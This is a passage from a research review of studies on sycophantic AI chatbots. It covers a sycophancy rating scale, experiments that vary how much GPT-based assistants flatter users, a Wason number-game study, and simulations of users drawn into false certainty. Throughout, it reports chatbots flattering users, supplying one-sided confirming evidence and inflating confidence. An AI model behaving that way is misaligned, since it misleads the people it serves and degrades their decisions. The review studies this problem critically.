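These experiments rely on researchers' own ideas of what flattery is. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) instead based a questionnaire on which behaviours people see as belonging together. They wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, then asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate how well each statement described the chatbot.

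The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to rate similarly. For example, people who thought a chatbot seemed eager to please also tended to think it flattered excessively. After the first two samples of 291 people each, eight statements remained, in three groups that the researchers call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In a third sample of 295 people, these three groups fitted the ratings better than a single measure of flattery did.

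In the second and third samples, participants read conversations in which the chatbot had instructions either to flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. Readers in the second sample rated the flattering chatbots far higher on the full scale, with a Cohen's d of 2.32. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average flattering conversation scored above about 99% of the challenging ones. In the third sample d was 1.57, which is still very large. Because the comparison chatbot challenged users, these figures don't show how well the scale would distinguish a flattering chatbot from a default assistant.

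The next table shows how the flattering instructions affected each facet in the second sample, then how the facet correlated with trust, expected enjoyment and willingness to use the chatbot. The first correlation in each pair comes from the second sample and the other from the third.

| Facet | What the statements describe | Cohen's d | Trust | Enjoyment | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
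| Uncritical agreement | Supports the user's view and doesn't dispute or question it | 2.17 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.03, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | Flatters excessively, seems eager to please and tries to win the user's favour | 1.85 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.19, −0.23 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | Seems enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to take part | 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.32 |

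Readers liked chatbots that seemed excited and disliked ones that seemed obsequious. Agreement made almost no difference to how much they liked or trusted a chatbot, although they thought agreeing chatbots were more empathetic. The good and bad impressions largely cancelled out in the scale's total score, so the total had little relationship with liking. A researcher who used only the total could miss that people like one part of flattery and dislike another.

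The wording of the statements accounts for some of this. Calling flattery "excessive" is a criticism by definition, and saying that a chatbot was trying to win favour accuses it of having a motive, whereas "enthusiastic" is usually a compliment. Readers who already disliked a chatbot for some other reason might have called its praise excessive. Rehani and colleagues did not vary the three facets separately, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

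It is also unclear whether excitement is part of flattery. In the second sample, the challenging chatbots scored 3.51 out of 5 for excitement, not far below the flattering ones at 3.93. A teacher can be excited by a question and still tell the student that the answer is wrong. Rehani and colleagues concede that excitement is, at least in theory, the facet least necessary for people to perceive a chatbot as sycophantic.

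#### Language models as raters

The researchers also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three distinguished flattering chatbots from challenging ones even more sharply than people did, with d between 4.47 and 5.09. But the models' ratings did not match those of human readers. GPT-4 rated the flattering chatbots 2.16 points higher on excitement, while readers in the second sample rated them 0.42 points higher.

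Researchers often use a language model for manipulation checks, to test whether their chatbots behaved as intended. Eder and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 classify 50 simulated conversations, and it identified the chatbot's opinion correctly in all of them. Such a check can show that a chatbot followed its instructions, but participants may barely notice a difference that a language model can easily detect.

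### Why flattery can please until people notice it

Rating a chatbot as obsequious or low in authenticity involves judging its motive. Readers who rate a chatbot as obsequious think it is trying to win someone over, and Sun and Wang asked almost the same thing in one of their questions. When people think praise is an attempt to please them, they can no longer use it to judge whether their idea was any good. They also have a reason to discount the chatbot's other opinions, including its agreement.

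Before that point, praise and agreement can help a flattering chatbot by making it seem warmer and more like a person. Users can also take its approval as a sign that they reasoned well. But many notice when the flattery is blatant. Of the people whose chatbot both adapted to their view and complimented them, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, which is nearly half if the groups were of equal size. One compared the chatbot to "a 'yes man'", saying that people tend not to take someone seriously if they always agree.

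People can still enjoy flattery when they notice it. Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed praise they knew was baseless, perhaps because a computer in a guessing game seemed to have nothing to gain from them. But that can't explain why Chan and Sengupta's participants came to like a store even though most of them recognised its motive.

Rehani and colleagues' participants also read other people's conversations, and onlookers tend to be less charmed by flattery than its recipients are. This could explain why uncritical agreement was unrelated to liking on their scale, while Eder and colleagues' participants, who chatted with the chatbots themselves, gave higher ratings to those that shared their opinions. To test this, researchers could have people rate their own chats on the scale, then have onlookers rate the same transcripts. If recipients gave lower scores for obsequiousness than onlookers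 did, and liked the chatbot more, that would support the idea that people often fail to notice flattery aimed at themselves.

Sun and Wang worry most about chatbots that agree with users in a neutral manner, because users may mistake the agreement for independent judgement and trust the chatbot more than its abilities justify. Removing the compliments from a flattering chatbot could make this problem worse if it still agreed with everything. Sun and Wang recommend that chatbots tell users when they are adapting to the users' opinions, and that complimentary chatbots keep giving balanced information even when it contradicts the user.

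## Making the ordinary assistant more or less flattering

Companies are more likely to make an existing assistant somewhat more agreeable or more critical than to release one that approves of everything or condemns every user. Two studies from 2026 tested such adjustments by comparing a default assistant with versions that flattered users to different degrees. Naveed and Fain tested one version that flattered less than the default and two that flattered more. Conlon and Schwardmann added one line of encouragement to an ordinary chatbot's instructions and compared both the ordinary and the encouraging versions with no conversation.

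### How much the default assistant already flatters

Naveed and Fain used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: an accuracy-first chatbot, the default assistant, a mildly flattering chatbot and a strongly flattering one.

In some of the tests, a user states an opinion and the model then chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. On a set of questions about language technology, the accuracy-first chatbot matched the user 54.8% of the time, the default assistant 71.7% and the strongly flattering chatbot 89.5%. Across three sets of questions, the default assistant's match rate ranged from 71.7% to 79.9%.

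The table shows results from other tests. For the third row, the researchers gave each version 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one quarrel from opposite sides, and counted how often it told both narrators they had done nothing wrong. For the fourth, they counted how often feedback on a user's work became more positive when the user claimed to like the work, excluding ties. For the last row, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

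| Behaviour | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both sides of a quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Praises work more if the user likes it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Gives the right answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

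The default assistant was much closer to the flattering chatbots on some measures than on others. It validated users often and praised work they liked at least as readily as the flattering versions did. But it seldom told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault, and under pressure from users it kept to the right answer far more often than the strongly flattering chatbot. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without that pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way without making it less knowledgeable.

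GPT-4o judged many of the replies in these tests, and it may classify replies differently from a person. Still, the gaps between the versions are large enough to show clearly that the default assistant was not a neutral baseline. Switching from the default to the mildly flattering chatbot would give a person more validation, but the increase would be smaller than from switching from the accuracy-first chatbot to the default.

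### Ratings of the four versions

In the first of Naveed and Fain's two experiments, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the four versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Discussions averaged about three and a half exchanges.

Participants gave the accuracy-first chatbot the lowest ratings on the five-point scales. After adjustment for the topic and people's initial opinions, it scored 0.78 points below the default on respect, 0.64 below on satisfaction and 0.52 below on trust. It also scored significantly lower than both flattering chatbots on respect and satisfaction.

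Neither flattering chatbot did significantly better than the default. Subtracting the adjusted differences from one another gives a rough comparison. On satisfaction, the accuracy-first chatbot scored 0.64 points lower than the default and 0.52 points lower than the strongly flattering chatbot. The default therefore scored about 0.12 points higher than the strongly flattering chatbot, and it scored about 0.17 points higher than the mildly flattering one. On respect, the default and the two flattering chatbots were within 0.1 points of each other.

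The experiment was too small to show that these three versions were equally popular. If the researchers split the 200 people evenly, each group had about 50. A difference between two groups of that size has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The margins of error on the reported differences in respect and satisfaction are between 0.25 and 0.3 points. If the comparisons between the default and the flattering chatbots were about as precise, strong flattery could have raised respect by a quarter of a point without the researchers detecting it.

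The rating scale may also have hidden an increase in satisfaction. The default assistant scored 4.41 out of 5, so many participants must have given it the top rating, and they could not have rated a more flattering chatbot any higher. A scale with more room at the top, or a direct choice between two chatbots, would better test whether users like extra flattery.

Participants gave the accuracy-first chatbot low ratings, but the reason is less clear. It was instructed to be brief and give little praise, while the flattering chatbots were instructed to be warm, so participants may have disliked its curt manner more than its disagreement. Warmth seemed to make people trust the critical AI more in Cheng and colleagues' written dilemmas, and it might also help an accuracy-first chatbot.

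The pattern resembles Rosenbaum's claim that disagreement repels people while agreement does little to attract them. But the default assistant agreed with users most of the time, so the result could also mean that agreement does attract people and the default assistant already agreed often enough to have that effect.

### Changes of opinion and revised emails

Participants rated their agreement with each proposal and their confidence before and after the discussion. The table gives the percentage of discussions in which each change occurred. The last two rows come from the second experiment, in which 198 other people revised emails.

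| Outcome | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Opinion became more extreme | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Gain in email score (out of 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

People changed their opinion about equally often in all four groups. Their views seemed less likely to become more extreme after talking to the accuracy-first chatbot, but this could be due to chance. With roughly 150 discussions per version, the gap of nine percentage points is about the smallest that can be distinguished from zero, and it is harder to distinguish when the same person contributes three discussions.

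More flattery did not harden opinions more often than the default did. This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding that a flattering chatbot increased extremity, because their increase was under 3 points on a 100-point scale. Naveed and Fain offered five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so each step covers a quarter of the scale, and many people could have become slightly more extreme without changing their answer.

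The direction of the changes did differ. Compared with the default, the accuracy-first chatbot shifted ratings 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals. One possible reason is that most participants supported the proposals at the start. If so, a chatbot that questioned their reasons would mainly argue against the proposals. If most participants had opposed them, the same behaviour might have moved ratings the other way.

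Average confidence rose by 0.38 points, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence rarely fell, but the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the accuracy-first chatbot as with the default. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on roughly 20 discussions in one group and 5 in the other, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. The test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction.

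A fall in confidence isn't necessarily bad, since someone who has heard a good objection to a plastics ban has reason to be less sure about the ban. It could also help explain the poor ratings, because people may be less satisfied with a conversation that leaves them doubting themselves. The strongly flattering chatbot doesn't quite fit this explanation. Its users rated it highly even though they lost confidence more often than the default chatbot's users, but that difference may well be due to chance.

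In the email experiment, participants wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked the chatbot for feedback at least twice and made the revisions themselves. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the first and final drafts with no information about which chatbot had given the feedback.

People who used the accuracy-first chatbot added more words than those who used the mildly flattering one, but their final emails were no better. Adjusted for the quality of the first draft, final scores in the strongly flattering group were between 0.11 points lower and 0.19 points higher than in the default group, so a large effect of flattery on these emails is unlikely.

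The task may have given flattery little chance to do harm. Nearly two-thirds of participants described their English as advanced, and the task was only to write a simple complaint. The researchers also told every version of the chatbot that its role was to help participants improve their writing and that it could point out problems. This partly contradicted the strongly flattering chatbot's instruction never to criticise, so it probably behaved less extremely with emails than in the policy discussions.

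### How Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation

Conlon and Schwardmann could detect much smaller effects, because their participants had just over 10,000 conversations. Each person completed three or four tasks without a chatbot, three or four with the default assistant and three or four with the more flattering chatbot, in random order. The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default assistant's short prompt included instructions to be friendly and keep most replies to about two sentences, but none about agreeing or disagreeing.

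One task shows how the experimenters calculated polarisation. Participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters doubled any money sent, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Before deciding, participants said whether they were leaning towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing".

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the default assistant reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations on average. To illustrate with invented amounts, suppose that without a chatbot, people leaning towards sending a substantial amount send $2.00 on average and the others send $0.80. If individual choices have a standard deviation of $1, the gap between the two groups is 1.2 standard deviations. If the first group sends $1.88 after talking to the chatbot and the second sends $0.90, the gap falls to 0.98 standard deviations.

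They made the same calculation for all tasks at once by fitting this equation:

choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down + error

Up equals 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for the rest, and Down is the reverse. Chat equals 1 for those who talked to the chatbot. α is the average choice of people who leaned down and had no conversation, and β₀ is the gap between that average and the average for people who leaned up and had no conversation. β₁ is the chatbot's effect on people who leaned up, and β₂ is its effect on people who leaned down. The change in polarisation is β₁ − β₂, which in the example is −0.12 − 0.10 = −0.22.

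Dividing by the standard deviation lets the researchers combine dollars, percentages and forecasts. It also means the result doesn't measure whether people made better choices. A chatbot that persuades a participant to send some of the $3 reduces polarisation, but it doesn't help him if he would really prefer to keep the money.

### An agreeable assistant that moderated decisions

The default assistant took the participant's side more often than not. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the boredom of a counting job or the extra pay for doing more of it, and had a language model record which ones each chatbot raised. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. The difference was 59 points for the more flattering chatbot.

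The next table shows each chatbot's effect relative to no conversation, in standard deviations. "Confidence in the first leaning" compares how sure the two groups were that the right choice was above a fixed point, such as $1.50 in the sharing task. A positive number means people who had leaned in opposite directions became more confident of opposite answers.

| Outcome | Default assistant | More flattering chatbot |
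|---|---|---|
| Polarisation of choices | −0.22 | −0.03, not significant |
| Polarisation of confidence in the first leaning | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the exact choice, in tasks with no correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The default assistant reduced the gap in choices in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the reduction was significant at the 10% level. If the chatbot had no effect, about one or two tasks would show a significant reduction by chance. The only significant increase in the gap, also at the 10% level, was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between simple and complex ones.

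More flattery removed most of the moderating effect. The more flattering chatbot made people more confident in the direction they had first leaned, but it didn't push their choices further apart than they would have been without AI. Researchers who measured only confidence could reasonably have concluded that flattery polarises people. Added confidence might matter more for decisions that people can revisit later than it did here, because it could discourage them from reconsidering.

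Adding the line of encouragement made much more difference with the newer model, GPT-5.2. It changed the effect on polarisation from −0.26 to +0.05, compared with −0.17 to −0.12 for GPT-4o. The +0.05 is not significantly different from zero, but its margin of error extends to about 0.14, so a flattering GPT-5.2 may have polarised choices slightly.

The size of the overall reduction depends partly on three tasks in which participants had only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates can't become more cooperative, so a conversation can only leave this choice unchanged or reverse it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with how sure people were that one option was right, and adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the average reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13. It was still significant, but 0.13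 is probably the safer estimate for decisions in which people can move in both directions.

### Why the default assistant had this effect

Conlon and Schwardmann think the default assistant gave people useful information as well as agreeing with them. A person leaning towards a risky investment has probably already thought about the high returns. If the chatbot mentions three advantages and one danger, the danger may affect the decision most because it is the only new point. The researchers also suggest that people accept an objection more easily from an agreeable adviser, and that they may discount praise they have come to expect from chatbots.

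Some results support the idea that people learned something. In tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also reduced polarisation by 0.36 among people who at first misunderstood part of the task, compared with 0.19 among those who understood it, although this difference was not significant.

When the researchers entered three measures into the same analysis, the share of the chatbot's considerations that favoured the participant's side best predicted how far choices moved towards the participant's first leaning. Flattering language was the weakest predictor. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided facts, more than validation, make attitudes extreme, but the evidence is weaker than theirs because the chatbot's arguments partly depended on what the participant wrote. A stubborn participant may draw more support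 from the chatbot and would have stuck to the original choice anyway.

To reduce this problem, the researchers also rated only the chatbot's first reply to a standard opening message. In tasks where that reply was more supportive, the conversations reduced polarisation less. The chatbot could not have adapted this reply to a participant's personality, so the relationship can't be due entirely to stubborn participants.

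The researchers considered three other explanations and found evidence against each. If flattery had backfired by making people suspicious, the more flattering chatbot should have moderated choices more, but it moderated them less. If the default assistant had seemed critical only because participants had also met the flattering chatbot, the default's effect should have grown as they met more of the chatbots, but it did not differ significantly between the first five tasks and the last five. Random mistakes could also bring the two groups closer together, but conversations with the default assistant made answers more accurate.

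Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as a cause of the reduction in polarisation. Conversations with either chatbot lasted three minutes on average, and that much thinking might moderate people's choices, with strong flattery then cancelling the benefit. This could explain why only the default chatbot significantly reduced polarisation, although the reduction was no larger in tasks with longer deliberation. A group that spent three minutes thinking about the decision without a chatbot would separate the effect of time from the effect of the chatbot's advice.

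The result is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that an uninstructed GPT-4o had no significant effect on the extremity of political attitudes, but it doesn't show that the default chatbot would moderate political views. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity or pride, which forecasts of a company's earnings rarely do.

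### What the experts predicted

A result may seem more obvious once people know it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore surveyed 249 researchers, recruited through the mailing lists of three academic groups in experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. The survey described the 30 tasks and asked the researchers to predict how the default assistant would affect polarisation.

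Most of the experts, 84.7%, correctly expected the assistant to be flattering. Assuming it was, 82.3% predicted it would push choices further apart. Only 10% predicted a reduction of at least 0.13, the more cautious estimate from the experiment. Predictions were similar across academic fields and levels of seniority.

Even the experts who predicted a reduction in polarisation usually had a different reason for it. Nearly three-quarters of them thought flattery would reduce polarisation, for example because people would see through it. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the default assistant would bring choices together and that flattery would counteract this.

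The experts saw the experiment's tasks and expected flattery to do harm, which answers the possible objection that the researchers chose tasks where nobody would expect it to. But the survey may have encouraged this answer, because it first defined sycophancy and then asked the experts to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. If it had asked neutrally what happens when people discuss a decision with ChatGPT, more of the experts might have considered that the chatbot also supplies information.

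### Less useful and slightly less enjoyable

On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default assistant. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of about 65%, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

These differences are too small for most users to notice. The choice of model mattered more, since participants rated GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable than GPT-4o. But the experiment was large enough to rule out an appreciable advantage from extra flattery. The margin of error on enjoyment is about 0.03 points, so the true effect probably lies between a loss of 0.06 and no change. Naveed and Fain could have missed a gain several times larger than that.

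The loss of usefulness may be a side effect of short replies. A chatbot limited to two sentences has less room for information if it uses one for encouragement. In one task, for example, three people could each pay into a shared fund, which the experimenters increased by a fifth and divided equally. The default assistant worked out for one participant that each dollar he paid in would return only 40 cents to him. The more flattering chatbot told another that "trusting your instincts" would make the choice feel more secure. The first participant had supplied the numbers and asked about payoffs, so the two conversations aren't strictly comparable, but they show how reassurance can take the place of an answer.

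An assistant that writes longer replies could give the same information and add the encouragement, so people might like the more flattering version as much as the default, or more. Conlon and Schwardmann's results therefore apply most directly to brief practical advice, and less to long conversations meant to provide support.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the people most affected by flattery would use AI more, and whether participants would use it more for the tasks most affected. Before each of the first nine decisions, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They didn't favour tasks in which the chatbot made choices diverge.

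People who used AI at least weekly also moderated their choices more after talking to the default assistant than people who used it less. Experience may teach users to disregard the assistant's agreement and use the information it gives. But the researchers did not randomise how often people used AI, and those who find it informative may use it more.

### Whether liking levels off

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest from these ratings that companies may already have set flattery close to the level users like best. They sent the standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds favoured the user's leaning less than the experiment's default assistant did. They found no significant trend towards more flattery since 2024, as might be expected if companies had little to gain from adding it.

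Both experiments support the narrower claim that adding flattery to a default assistant does little to raise its ratings. Most of the evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose estimates are precise. Naveed and Fain extend it to discussions of public policy, but their margins of error are wide and their rating scale left little room for higher scores.

The claim that the default is near the best level needs evidence that people would also like the assistant less if it flattered less. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a less flattering version. Naveed and Fain did, but their accuracy-first chatbot differed sharply from the default in tone and readiness to disagree. Neither study included an assistant that was as warm as the default but slightly more willing to disagree. Users might like such an assistant as much as the default, or more.

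Yu and Rau (2026) compared five levels of approval in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply that was critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the flattery increased. The fall was clearest for work conflicts and disagreements about tasks.

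Perceived warmth usually peaked at the mildly supportive level too, but for personal conflicts about relationships it rose again with the most effusive replies. How much flattery users like best may depend on what they came for. Someone hurt by a friend may want an ally and find even excessive praise comforting, while someone deciding how to run a project wants an adviser with independent judgement.

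These readers judged replies to scripted conflicts, not to their own. In a live conversation about their own lives, people might still respond well to praise that Yu and Rau's participants found excessive. Tone and content also changed together across the five levels, so it is unclear whether readers lost trust because of the one-sided support or the gushing style.

Default assistants are also hard to place on this scale. Yu and Rau had ten current models respond to 20 real conflicts and used language models to rate how flattering the replies were. Most averages were low to moderate, but they varied by company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least flattering and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 among the most flattering. The language models did not use the rating scale exactly as people did, so we can't tell from these scores which assistants were past the point where human trust began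 to fall. But defaults that differ this much are unlikely to all be at the level users like best.

Further evidence comes from records of people choosing between two replies, which companies use to train their models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these records and found that the preferred reply was somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which suggests that people reward deserved validation more than flattery in general. Even a weak preference could matter if training repeatedly favours the more validating reply, although users would barely notice the change from any one step.

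In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model agreed with almost everything. LaMontagne describes the episode in *AI Sycophancy*, an article about a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The episode shows that too much flattery can provoke a backlash, but not how many users minded, because those who enjoyed the update had little reason to complain.

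The MIT researchers, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, plan to give people chatbots with different levels of flattery and measure how far their opinions shift and how good their decisions are. They will separately vary how much the chatbot bends its factual answer towards the user's belief and how much it reassures and praises the user. That could show whether people tire of praise sooner than agreement. LaMontagne's article describes the experiment as still under way and reports no results.

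## Tasks with a right answer

When a chatbot makes someone surer that immigration is too high, researchers can't tell whether the extra certainty is justified. On a question with a right answer, they can compare the gain in certainty with the gain in accuracy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks of this kind, the default assistant raised both, so its users had some reason to feel surer. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), however, people judged claims before and after receiving AI advice, and their confidence rose with every rhetorical style tested, including those that did not make their judgements more accurate.

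### Wason's number game

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" would typically try 8-10-12 and learn that it fitted. But the real rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 fitted even though the guess was wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that, as Klayman and Ha showed in 1987, trying triples that match a guess can reveal that the guess is too broad but not that it is too narrow. Revealing that a guess is too narrow requires a triple that the guess rules out, such as 1-2-3.

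Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths adapted this game for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had GPT-5.1 supply the triples, so participants no longer chose their own tests. Each of the 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did the same after each of two more triples from the chatbot.

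The researchers tested five versions of the chatbot. One gave triples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by two". Another gave triples that broke the guess but fitted the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third used a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant guessed. The other two, a default assistant and a flattering chatbot, had no instructions about which triples to choose. The flattering chatbot was meant to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. The design therefore separates confirming examples from praise.

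### Why confirming examples mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that confirming examples would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. After the first example, d₀, the reasoner gives each possible rule h a probability, p(h | d₀). She then tells the chatbot one rule, h*, which she picks in proportion to these probabilities. A rule she thinks is 90% likely therefore has a 90% chance of being the one she states. When the chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, she updates:

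p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Her new confidence in a rule is proportional to her old confidence times the probability of getting that example if the rule were true. If the chatbot ignores h* and draws its examples from the world, repeated updating leads her to the true rule, provided it is among those she is considering. A flattering chatbot draws d₁ from the examples that fit h*. She doesn't know this and uses the same formula, so she counts the example as support for her rule even though the chatbot chose it only because it fitted that rule.

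Her confidence can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she considers only two rules and thinks them equally likely before seeing any triple. The narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, allows 50 triples. The broad rule, any even numbers, allows 500 and is the true one. She assumes that triples are drawn at random from those the true rule allows, so the chance of getting 2-4-6 is 1 in 50 under the narrow rule and 1 in 500 under the broad one. Seeing 2-4-6 therefore raises the odds for the narrow rule from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

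So far she has made no mistake. She then tells the chatbot the narrow rule and gets 8-10-12, which raises her odds on that rule to 100:1. Next she gets 20-22-24, which raises them to 1,000:1, or 99.9%. But the chatbot would have sent triples like these whichever rule was true, so her odds should have stayed at 10:1. If it had drawn two triples at random from the broad rule, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one didn't fit the narrow rule and showed her she was wrong.

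Out of 110 people in her position after the first example, about 100 would state the narrow rule and 10 the broad one. The 100 get a confirming triple and become 99% sure of the narrow rule. The other 10 get a triple that fits the broad rule. For nine of them, it breaks the narrow rule, so their confidence in that rule drops to zero. For the tenth, it fits both rules, and she becomes 99% sure of the narrow one. Average confidence in the narrow rule across all 110 is still 91%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, most individuals grow surer but the group gets no closer to the truth.

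The argument depends on how people assume the chatbot finds its examples. If the reasoner thought it picked triples without regard to the rule and then reported whether they fitted, a triple that fits both rules would be no evidence for either, and her confidence should not change.

### Discovery and confidence in the experiment

The table shows how many participants found the rule and how their confidence changed between the first and last ratings.

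| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Flattering, no instruction about examples | 11.8% | At most +9.5 |
| Confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default assistant, so the assistant was a worse source of examples than a random list. The experiment does not show that people would have done better on their own, because nobody played without a chatbot. The result is therefore compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people were more accurate with a conversation than without one.

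The ratings also show overconfidence. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. The other groups should have started at about the same level, since everyone had seen only 2-4-6 by then. The default assistant's users therefore finished at about 62 or higher on average, though only 6% had found the rule. The random group finished at 43 or lower on average, and 30% had found it. Among participants who never found the rule, those who saw confirming examples still became 10.5 points more confident, while those who saw disconfirming ones became 15.8 points less confident.

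Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant suppressed discovery about as much as a chatbot explicitly told to be sycophantic (the confirming version, not the one that praised people). The default and confirming groups did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. The researchers also tested whether the two discovery rates were equivalent, but the test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points. That is larger than the difference between the default assistant and the disconfirming chatbot, which they treat as real. The experiment clearly shows that random examples worked best, but it gives weaker evidence for the order of the other four conditions.

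Praise did no detectable extra harm. Discovery was twice as common with the flattering chatbot as with the default assistant, but with about 100 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Rathje and colleagues' experiment on facts and validation had a similar result.

The disconfirming chatbot helped less than one might expect, perhaps because its triples ruled out one narrow guess while suggesting another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but fits "increases in equal steps". A random triple such as 10-4-28 rules out both, and any other rule that requires the numbers to rise. Participants still have to think of the right rule, which may be why most of the random group lost confidence without finding it.

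More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. Participants who were stuck may have been the most likely to leave, which would make the random group's discovery rate look too high. But if everyone who dropped out had failed, the rate would still have been about 25%, roughly four times the default assistant's.

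It is unclear why the default assistant gave such unhelpful examples. Its training may have rewarded agreement, but it may also have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests language models as players of Wason's game and looks for ways to reduce their confirmation bias. A chatbot that tends to choose confirming tests when it plays alone might also suggest them to users, even if nobody had trained it to please people.

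### Users who know about the flattery

The reasoner in this argument doesn't suspect the chatbot, so a warning might protect her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Each user starts undecided between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and states an opinion in every round. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. In some rounds it picks one at random, and in the others it gives whichever reply best supports the stated opinion. The researchers counted how often a user became at least 99% sure of the false possibility within 100 rounds.

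When the chatbot flattered in every round and could invent evidence, half of the unsuspecting users ended up in this state. Fewer did when it could use only true evidence, but the rate still rose with the amount of flattery, because the chatbot could leave out whatever contradicted the user.

Warned users, who knew the chatbot's strategy and estimated how often it was flattering them, also did better. But when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still became sure of the false possibility more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because constant support revealed the flattery. Warned users were more vulnerable to a truthful flatterer than to one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

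The simulations show that a chatbot can mislead a perfect reasoner with true but one-sided statements, but they don't show how often this happens to real people. The researchers chose the strength of the evidence arbitrarily, and the simulated users read only the chatbot's replies. Real users may do worse because they reason less well, or better because a doctor or a newspaper contradicts the chatbot.

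### Debugging with a flattering assistant

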